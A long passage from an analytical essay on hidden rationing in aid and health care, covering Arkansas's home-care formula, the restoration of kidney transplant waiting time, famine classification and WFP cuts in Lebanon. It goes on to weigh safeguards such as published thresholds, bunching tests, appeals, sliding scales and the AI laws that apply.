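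The 2018 ruling covered everyone but was narrower in substance. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, Griffen found that its notice had not explained the nature and significance of the new method. The department responded with an emergency rule. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that Griffen saw this as a violation of the order. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the Supreme Court disagreed, so the department had been entitled to continue using the formula. None of these rulings decided how many hours of care anyone needed. The right to proper notice let people object before a rule took effect but did not entitle them to more care.

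### Did the formula measure need or enforce a budget?

The state's best argument was consistency. Federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, one of them wrote after Griffen's ruling that they "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", so nurses could not simply go back to setting the hours.

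The concern is reasonable, because two nurses may give the same person different hours of care, and no one deserves less help for having a less sympathetic nurse. Working groups that classify hunger have a similar problem. But a formula can also consistently give everyone too little.

The size of the cuts is inconclusive. The 43 percent figure is an average for seven people who sued, and those who lost the most had the most reason to sue. The nurses may also have allocated more care than people needed.

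The formula sorted people into groups by their answers, which was at least an attempt to measure need, and assigned each group a number of hours, which was an allocation rule. If Arkansas had doubled its budget, people's answers would have stayed the same, but the state could have raised the hours for every group. The state would be rationing covertly if it gave a woman who needed 50 hours only 30 to fit its budget, and told her that an objective assessment had found she needed 30.

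Changes in individual and total hours would show whether this happened in Arkansas. If the formula only made decisions more consistent, some people should have gained hours and others lost them, while the total changed little. A fall in the total would suggest that the formula was used to save money, unless the nurses had been allocating too many hours. The Associated Press reported reductions for thousands of people, which suggests savings, but its report leaves out anyone who gained hours. Griffen later ordered the department to publish figures, but they count assessments rather than hours.

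The other evidence would come from nurses who did not know the formula's result. They could visit a random sample of people from each group and record how long it takes to wash, dress and feed them. If people regularly needed more time than their group was allotted, the hours did not reflect need, even if the formula assigned them consistently.

### Giving patients their waiting time back

The US kidney transplant network found a way to compensate people for a past error. Doctors assess kidney function with a blood-based estimate called eGFR, where a lower number means worse function. Older formulas adjusted it for race, which gave Black patients values about 16 to 18 percent higher, according to ConsultantLive. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were, so these patients were later to start accumulating waiting time for a transplant.

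Suppose waiting time starts when the estimate falls to 20. With a 17 percent adjustment, a Black patient's unadjusted result of 20 would be recorded as 23.4, and it would have to fall to about 17 before waiting time could start.

Removing race from an algorithm's inputs is the right correction only when the adjustment for race is the mistake, as it was in the kidney formula. The hospital risk score was biased even though it did not use race.

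The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) banned race-based estimates from July 2022. The ban helped future patients, but people already on the list kept the later start dates the old formula had given them. On 5 December 2022, OPTN's board unanimously approved a remedy, set out in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Every kidney transplant programme had to identify the Black candidates on its list whom the old formula might have delayed, recalculate their results, and apply to have the lost time restored. Patients did not have to know about the error or ask for a review. Programmes had until 3 January 2024 to finish, and UNOS's *Implementation notice* required them to write to all their listed candidates before and after the process.

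More than 21,000 people got waiting time back, averaging just over a year and a half each, according to the American Kidney Fund. A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarised by HealthDay (2026), linked the policy to about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

The gain in transplants is small compared with the waiting time restored because the policy did not increase the supply of kidneys. Patients who moved up the list moved others down, though those others had been ahead partly because of the error. The policy came too late for anyone who had died waiting, and it could not help people who never got onto a list.

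The network could repair the error because clinics had kept the old test results and could use them to work out when each patient should have qualified. Waiting time is also unusually easy to restore, whereas missed care, such as a bath that a disabled person went without in 2016, cannot be made up later.

### What a patient can do that a district cannot

People in Arkansas saw their care hours fall, knew which agency had cut them, and could compare the new figure with the one their nurse had set. The seven plaintiffs got a court order 12 days after they sued. Kidney patients got a letter about the review, and many got their lost time back.

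People in a district left off a famine map have none of this. In western Tigray in 2021, analysts had issued no finding that residents could challenge, and there was no earlier measurement for comparison. Residents cannot ask for a famine review. If analysts later discover that a district was starving, no rule gives it higher priority to make up for the food it missed. The closest equivalent is the longer window in the Central African Republic's plan, which continued to count people whom agencies had missed.

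The hospital's patients were in some ways more like the people of that district. A patient whom the software ranked too low lost nothing they already had, so they had little reason to suspect a mistake. Even a patient who saw their own score could not have detected the bias, which appeared only when researchers compared thousands of patients. Patients also had no obvious rule to invoke. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the algorithm had broken no rule that a regulator could enforce.

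## Safeguards against hidden rationing

Health policy has a well-known test of whether an organisation limits help fairly. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin called it "accountability for reasonableness". Britain's National Health Service, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have all drawn on it, according to Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*. It has four conditions:

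- Publicity: the organisation openly states its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: people who are willing to justify their own claims can accept those reasons as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited money.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision and get it revised.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

*Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains that the approach assumes people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. One planner may want to feed the starving first and another to save the most lives per dollar, but both might accept the result of a process that considered their reasons.

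### What the four conditions miss

In 2015 WFP ran short of money for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. *Quantifying Vulnerability*, by the anthropologist Firoz, describes how WFP cut its monthly food voucher from $27 a person to $19 and then to $13.50, for at most five people per household. A family of seven went from $189 a month to $67.50. Between August and September WFP also dropped more than 125,000 people without reassessing them. It wrote in a report that their households were "not the most vulnerable" and that it expected them to manage. In the same report, it put 70 percent of Syrian households below the poverty line.

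WFP rationed openly when it reduced the voucher, but it came close to hidden rationing when it removed families. Describing those families as "not the most vulnerable" may have been true, since the phrase only compares households. But expecting them to manage without help was a claim about their need, and WFP had done no new assessment to support it.

WFP clearly failed on publicity and appeal. Refugees got a text message saying that their aid would end, with no explanation. Staff of the charity that ran the hotline did not know the reasons either and could not reopen cases. Charities could not always see the formula behind the scores. *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* cites two studies which found that intensive care units also fell short on both conditions.

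Meeting all four conditions might not be enough. Badano objects that the relevance condition excludes very little. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England must fund, endorses the framework and weighs cost-effectiveness against the severity of an illness, innovation, and special concern for children, disadvantaged groups and people near the end of life. Almost any reason has some bearing on value for money. Without a rule for weighing these reasons, Badano argues, custom or vested interests can decide the outcome.

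Badano also objects to how much weight the framework lets organisations give to total benefit. If planners only add up years of healthy life, giving 1,000 people one extra week each counts for more than giving one person 19 extra years. UN appeals tend to favour the worst off instead, but the four conditions would allow either approach.

Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, argues that Daniels never makes clear what kind of fairness the process provides. Any result of a fair lottery is fair, but a fair trial can still convict an innocent person. Rid thinks the framework is closer to the lottery, with some constraints, and that its conditions need more detail.

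An allocation rule may be fair because people chose it fairly, but a label that estimates need can be wrong even if the process behind it was fair. The four conditions therefore suit decisions about who gets help better than findings about who needs it, and other safeguards have to protect the estimates. The conditions also apply only once someone admits to setting a limit, but in covert rationing nobody has declared a decision that others could examine or appeal.

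### Estimating need before looking at the budget

The most direct safeguard is for one team to estimate need and publish the result before another team decides what it can afford. OCHA could require its country teams to publish the number of people in need on a fixed date, before they discuss funding. This would take some time and perhaps a few extra staff. Funding could still influence the estimate, because analysts know roughly what donors will give and many work for agencies that depend on the money. But readers would have a record to compare with later counts. If Chad's planners had first published a count under the old rules, readers could have seen how much of the 42 percent fall came from the new rules.

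Agencies should also publish how many people in need they leave without help. For 2026, OCHA counted 239 million people in need and planned to help 135 million, which leaves 104 million. It could add that number to its headline figures without collecting new data. An agency could still make the number look smaller by narrowing the definition of need, or by cutting rations to a third so that the same food reaches more people. To prevent this, it should publish counts under both the old and new definitions whenever the definition changes, and report the amount of food delivered as well as the number of people reached.

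WFP could have been equally honest in a text message, telling refugees that it had run out of money for their households and had not checked whether they could manage without aid. The message would not have restored their aid, but they would have known that this depended on more funding, not a new assessment. Other charities would also have had less reason to treat the cut as evidence that a family was coping. That mattered because, Firoz reports, a low vulnerability score could disqualify people from other kinds of aid too.

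### An entitlement for the unassessed

In Lebanon, the survey behind the vulnerability scores covered only refugees registered with UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. UNHCR once estimated that up to half a million more refugees in the country were unregistered. They had no score, which put them in much the same position as people in a grey area on an IPC map.

The IPC already has a label for places with too little evidence to classify, but no allocation rule goes with it. Donors could agree that an "unknown" label triggers funding for an assessment and for a minimum amount of food or cash, which agencies would deliver as soon as they could get in, without waiting for the assessment's results.

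The minimum payment for areas whose phase is unknown has to be low enough that people in serious need gain from an assessment. Suppose donors pay $10 per inhabitant for a Phase 4 area, $5 for Phase 3, nothing for Phase 2 and $3 if the phase is unknown. Officials in a district that is really in Phase 4 would gain $7 per inhabitant by letting surveyors in. Officials in a Phase 2 district would lose $3 per inhabitant, so they might keep surveyors out. Donors could limit this by ending the minimum payment after a set period, unless surveyors had tried to enter and failed.

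That incentive works only on officials who want their people to get aid. An army besieging a town doesn't want aid to get in, so money reserved for the town may sit unused while people elsewhere go hungry. Moving the money after a few months would reduce the waste, but the town might get nothing when the siege ended. If donors trusted each other to pay, they could lend the reserve to other operations and promise to replace it once aid could enter the town.

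### Thresholds fixed in advance, and tests for bunching

Whoever runs a classification can publish the threshold, the method and the final date for accepting data before the data arrive. This takes little effort and makes it harder to change the threshold to fit a budget or a political demand.

Setting a rule in advance also locks in any mistakes in it, as when Malawi's drought insurance assumed the wrong variety of maize. The rule therefore needs regular scheduled revisions and a procedure for urgently correcting errors, whether they denied help or gave too much. A threshold set in advance can also still be based on the budget, like California's cap on "high risk" patients. Publishing a second threshold, based only on the chance of harm, would show how many people the cap leaves out.

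Outside researchers can then test for bunching at the threshold, as Michelson and colleagues did for the IPC. The test takes little work once the results are public, but it needs a lot of them. If a smooth curve predicts 100 areas just below the threshold, the actual count would typically differ by about 10 by chance, so a surplus of 46 would stand out. In a small country where the curve predicts only four areas, the count would typically differ by two, and a surplus of the same proportion would be fewer than two areas, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

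Repeating the test every year could help show whether funding shortages influence the labels, which the original study could not do. If the surplus just below the crisis line grew when funding fell and shrank when funding recovered, that would suggest such an influence but would not prove it, since wars and droughts also change from year to year. Analysts who knew about the test might also lower their estimates more evenly, which the test would not detect.

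### Reviewers, and who pays for the work

The Famine Review Committee examines suspected famines, but the line between Phases 2 and 3, which affects far more places, rarely gets an outside check. The IPC could have independent analysts re-estimate 50 randomly chosen areas a year without seeing the working groups' conclusions. Suppose the two estimates for an area typically differ by 15 percentage points, in either direction. The average difference across 50 areas would still be accurate to within about

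1.96 × 15 / √50 ≈ 4

percentage points. That would be enough to show whether groups generally estimated 10 points too low, though not which areas were wrong.

The reviewers would need to be paid, but they would cause no delay if they worked after publication. Their main limitation is that they would use the same surveys. If a survey missed the hungriest families, the original estimate and the reviewers' estimate would both be too low, so some of the 50 areas would need a new survey. Reviewers' judgements can also be disputed, as the Famine Review Committee's were over Gaza.

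Independence matters little if a funder can shut down a classifier whose findings it dislikes. In December 2024, FEWS NET withdrew an alert at the request of the US government, which funded it. A month later, the US aid freeze closed FEWS NET. The freeze was not a response to any finding, but it showed how vulnerable a system with a single funder is. According to Devex, the cuts also severely weakened the IPC's ability to gather data.

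Donors could protect a classifier by paying several years in advance into a common fund, with no donor providing more than, say, a quarter. They would give up some control over their money, and a donor with a tight budget may not want to commit it so early. Because the fund would also protect poor work, donors should be able to end support after a scheduled evaluation of accuracy, but not in response to a single finding. The fund would not help if all the donors cut aid at once, as many did in 2025.

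### Appeals by people and by places

The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) gives two examples from Bangladesh of what an appeal can change. Officials had wrongly removed Razia, a Rohingya refugee, from a food register. A chatbot passed the problem to a person who could correct it, and she was back on the register within a day. Azmat, an elderly refugee who could not update his biometric record, lost his aid because he could not reach anyone able to fix the problem.

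Appeals take staff time. If the 125,000 people whom WFP dropped in Lebanon lived in households of five, and a fifth of those 25,000 households had appealed, there would have been 5,000 appeals. In one visit that Firoz observed, the assessment took about 45 minutes, so with travel an assessor might manage five a day. At that rate, the appeals would have taken 1,000 working days, or 50 assessors for a month. That is a lot for an agency already cutting food, but it is not impossible.

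An agency also needs to set aside some places for people who win their appeals. Otherwise every successful appeal takes help from someone else, which gives staff a reason to refuse appeals. Appeals favour people who have a phone, speak the right language and are confident enough to complain. Agencies can partly make up for this by looking for errors themselves, as kidney transplant programmes did when they restored patients' waiting time without being asked.

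Places need a different kind of appeal, since residents cannot request a famine review. The IPC could let local health workers or community organisations request one if they provided basic evidence, such as arm measurements of a set number of children. It would have to reply by a deadline and publish its reasons for any refusal. MSF's survey in Zamzam would easily have qualified in early 2024. The IPC would need more staff to handle requests, and weak requests could draw analysts away from places in greater need. People in a town like Dilling might still be unable to collect even this much evidence.

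### Sliding scales instead of a single line

An agency can also reduce the harm from a wrong label by making less depend on it. Suppose it scores people's needs from 0 to 100 and has a voucher worth $27 a month. Under a cut-off, everyone who scores 50 or more gets the full voucher. Under a sliding scale, people get nothing below 30 and the full amount above 70, and between those points they get

voucher = $27 × (score − 30) / 40

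If scores are spread evenly, both rules cost the same.

| Score | Cut-off at 50 | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | Nothing | $10.80 |
| 51 | $27 | $14.18 |
| 55 | $27 | $16.88 |
| 75 | $27 | $27 |

An assessor who wrongly records a score of 46 instead of 51 costs someone $27 under the cut-off and $3.38 under the sliding scale. The sliding scale also leaves less to gain from moving a score across a line, which should reduce bunching.

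The drawback is that someone who scores 55 gets $10 less than before. If $27 buys just enough food, $16.88 is too little, while the agency gives small amounts to people who need them less. A sliding scale works better for cash and hours of care than for famine relief, where a third of a ration may not keep anyone alive. It also works better for dividing aid among people than among places, because opening an aid operation has a fixed cost.

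### What the law requires

Most of these safeguards would be voluntary. The main AI laws partly overlap with them, but those laws protect individuals more than places and hardly apply to the UN.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| US minimum practices for high-impact federal AI | 3 April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general date of application | 2 August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in areas such as benefits and triage | 2 December 2027 |
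| EU deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, including health care. Systems that triage emergency patients or set health insurance prices are also high-risk. Their owners will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

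Because older systems have a later deadline, a public authority that introduces a benefits model in November 2027 can run it for 32 months before having to comply, as long as it does not significantly change the model's design.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also lets people who are significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendment did not postpone this article, so the right has formally existed since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

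An explanation would have helped the refugees in Lebanon if the law had applied there, but it is not an appeal, because it does not entitle anyone to a different decision. Only a person who is subject to a decision has the right to an explanation, so the residents of a district with the wrong phase probably could not request one. The Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, which could exclude a formula like the one Arkansas used to set hours of home care.

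The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo on federal AI in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. ML Strategies (2025) lists access to insurance, housing and other programmes among the decisions covered. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal, or stop using them. The memo also tells agencies to assess AI with target variables that anticipate real outcomes, which is where the hospital risk score failed.

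The requirements have remained in place through a change of government. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' memos to the same decade of work by civil society, industry and academics.

Compliance was uneven when the deadline passed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses. The State Department listed two and gave no information about appeals for either. The Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, had published no update and did not respond to questions.

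The Department of Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant from "high-impact" to "not high-impact", which exempted them from the requirements. The change may well have been correct, since an office assistant is unlikely to decide anyone's benefits. But it shows that the rules also depend on a label, and an agency that lacks the resources to meet them has a reason to change the label. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of such decisions and of any waivers, which makes relabeling easier to notice. The memo does not bind states or private hospitals, so it would not have covered Arkansas's formula or the hospital score.

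### What binds the United Nations

Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from lawsuits unless it waives its immunity, so a refugee whom the World Food Programme wrongly removes from a list normally cannot sue the agency. US courts dismissed a case by Haitian cholera victims against the UN because of this immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes.

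The AI Act's own exemption for international organisations is narrower. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it covers cooperation on law enforcement and the courts and does not mention food aid. That makes little difference if nobody can enforce the Act against a UN agency. European charities have no such immunity, but a list that one draws up for its own aid programme abroad may not count as a public benefit under the Act.

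UN agencies are therefore bound mainly by their own policies and the terms of their grants. UN bodies agreed on shared principles for the ethical use of AI in 2022. UNHCR has since released an AI strategy that covers work as sensitive as deciding who is a refugee, according to Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees*. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applies Daniels and Sabin's framework to a Ugandan hospital, accepts voluntary regulation as a form of enforcement. Voluntary regulation may be the only kind UN agencies face unless donors make published thresholds and a way to appeal decisions a condition of funding. Donors have the power to do this, but they would have to pay for it, and the published figures would show how much need they had left unmet.

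### Three proposals from 2026

In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) make the strictest demand, that no AI system should determine access to aid unless people can appeal and a human has clear authority to reverse the result. They also define human review more carefully than most, requiring that reviewers have the power to intervene, an understanding of the system's limits, and records of its inputs and outputs. The doctors who reviewed the hospital risk score could depart from it, but they could not see that it was measuring cost instead of illness.

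Vinck and Pham tested large language models on accounts of people's needs. The models did reasonably well when people directly mentioned hunger or shelter, and less well with discrimination or physical danger, which people may describe indirectly out of fear or shame. If an agency used such a model to rank needs, it could leave out people who were afraid to speak plainly, and the ranking would appear to show that they needed less.

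They want "enforceable legal obligations" on how agencies keep, share and delete data, but it is hard to decide who would enforce them against an organisation that nobody can sue. Their demand for appeals is more practical, since an agency can set up an appeals process on its own.

In their *Nature Food* commentary on forecasts, Anderson and colleagues recommend numbering every version of a model so that people can later find out which assumptions produced a forecast, according to WorldPop's summary. They also recommend using data that do not identify individuals and having an analyst review every forecast. Requiring review is sensible where analysts are available. Where there are none, publishing a forecast clearly marked "unreviewed" may be better than publishing nothing, as long as no one cuts aid because of it. Protecting individuals' data is also right, but it can make a disputed figure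 harder to check, as with the child measurements in Gaza. Letting a few independent auditors see the individual records would help protect privacy while allowing disputed figures to be checked.

Aid agencies seldom make a formal decision to adopt AI, according to *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now based partly on 70 interviews. More often, a supplier adds it to a product agencies already use, through an update or an add-on. Agencies choose software largely on price and check it once, when they buy it, so nobody examines later changes.

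An agency cannot publish a rationing threshold it does not know about. Coppi recommends treating any outside digital system as if it might contain an algorithm, and monitoring it for as long as the agency uses it. A small charity could not do this for every system, so it would do better to start with software that sorts, scores or ranks people, and require suppliers to announce any change to it. Coppi thinks it is safest for agencies to lead the development of their own open-source systems, but accepts that most cannot currently pay for this.

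### Can a model make a moral choice?

The National's article objects to any use of AI for triage. It argues that choosing whom to save is a moral act that nobody can write into an algorithm, because people disagree about what "life-saving" should mean. It adds that a model trained on past aid would learn to give neglected crises lower priority and, unlike an aid worker, would not feel the weight of refusing someone.

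The point about neglected crises is well founded, since the hospital score learned to give Black patients less for much the same reason. The point about moral choice is also right, but it distinguishes models from people less clearly than it seems to. A model can apply an allocation rule but cannot justify it, and the same is true of a form that an aid worker fills in. The article itself concedes that aid workers already run "a kind of AI" by hand.

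Firoz watched Mahmoud, an assessor for a charity in Lebanon, ask a refugee how he was. The man replied "good", as people do, and Mahmoud gave the household five out of five for dignity. He also gave top marks for safety and privacy without asking about either. The family did not know what he had written, and Mahmoud did not know how his managers would use it. A colleague at another charity described a scoring method that counted families as less needy if they could afford sugar, although Syrians use a lot of it in tea.

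These human judgements were no more open than a model's, and the IPC's working groups also meet in private. A model may even be easier to examine, because researchers can run it on thousands of cases and compare the results, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital data. But they can do so only if its owner lets them, and the UN agencies in Lebanon did not always show the formula even to their partner charities.

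People who are refused resources benefit more from knowing who chose the rule, why, and how to challenge it than from the official's unease about the decision. A named person should take responsibility for the choice of target variable, threshold and allocation rule, whether a person or a model then applies them.

### Does openness invite cheating and delay?

People who know how a score works can try to change it. Aid workers in Lebanon told Firoz that some refugees hid appliances or moved into poorer housing before a visit. One charity trained its assessors to be suspicious of locked rooms. Governments and armed groups can influence a score far more than a family can. Analysts also seem to respond to the IPC's published 20 percent line. If an agency published every question and its weight, cheating would be easier, and some of the aid would go to people who needed it less.

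But secrecy did not prevent cheating in Lebanon, if the aid workers were right. It left refugees guessing what would count, and honest families had no way to spot a mistake. Secrecy also does little to stop the most powerful cheats, because government officials sit on the IPC's working groups and would know the thresholds even if the public did not.

Agencies can publish what they are trying to measure, the threshold, and how many people fall on each side of it, while keeping the exact weights from the public until the round is over. Independent reviewers could see the weights from the start. Random visits would catch some false answers and would cost less than visiting everyone.

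Another option is to use facts that are hard to fake. After 2016, WFP and its partners in Lebanon stopped visiting households and instead calculated scores from the family details in UNHCR's registration records. A family could no longer gain by hiding a television, but it also could not show an assessor that its roof leaked or that its income had stopped. Making a score harder to manipulate often makes it less responsive to real need, so this approach needs a good appeals process.

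A sliding scale reduces the temptation to exaggerate. In the earlier example, someone with a score of 46 who exaggerates by five points gains $27 under the cut-off but only $3.38 under the sliding scale. Cheating can still do harm, because many more people can gain a little. If scores are spread evenly and everyone exaggerates by five points, the total cost is the same under both rules. The sliding scale saves money only if people are less willing to lie for $3 than for $27, which seems likely.

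Delay is most worrying when people are starving. A three-week review may be too long, and an appeal that stops a food convoy would be indefensible. But most of these safeguards need not delay aid. Agencies can publish thresholds before a crisis, test for bunching after it, and deliver food while a review is under way. If the review finds that the need was smaller, they will have wasted some food. An agency that wants to remove someone from a list can likewise keep helping them until their appeal is decided. That costs money, so an agency that has already spent its budget may have to stop helping before the decision, and it should then say that it ran out of money.
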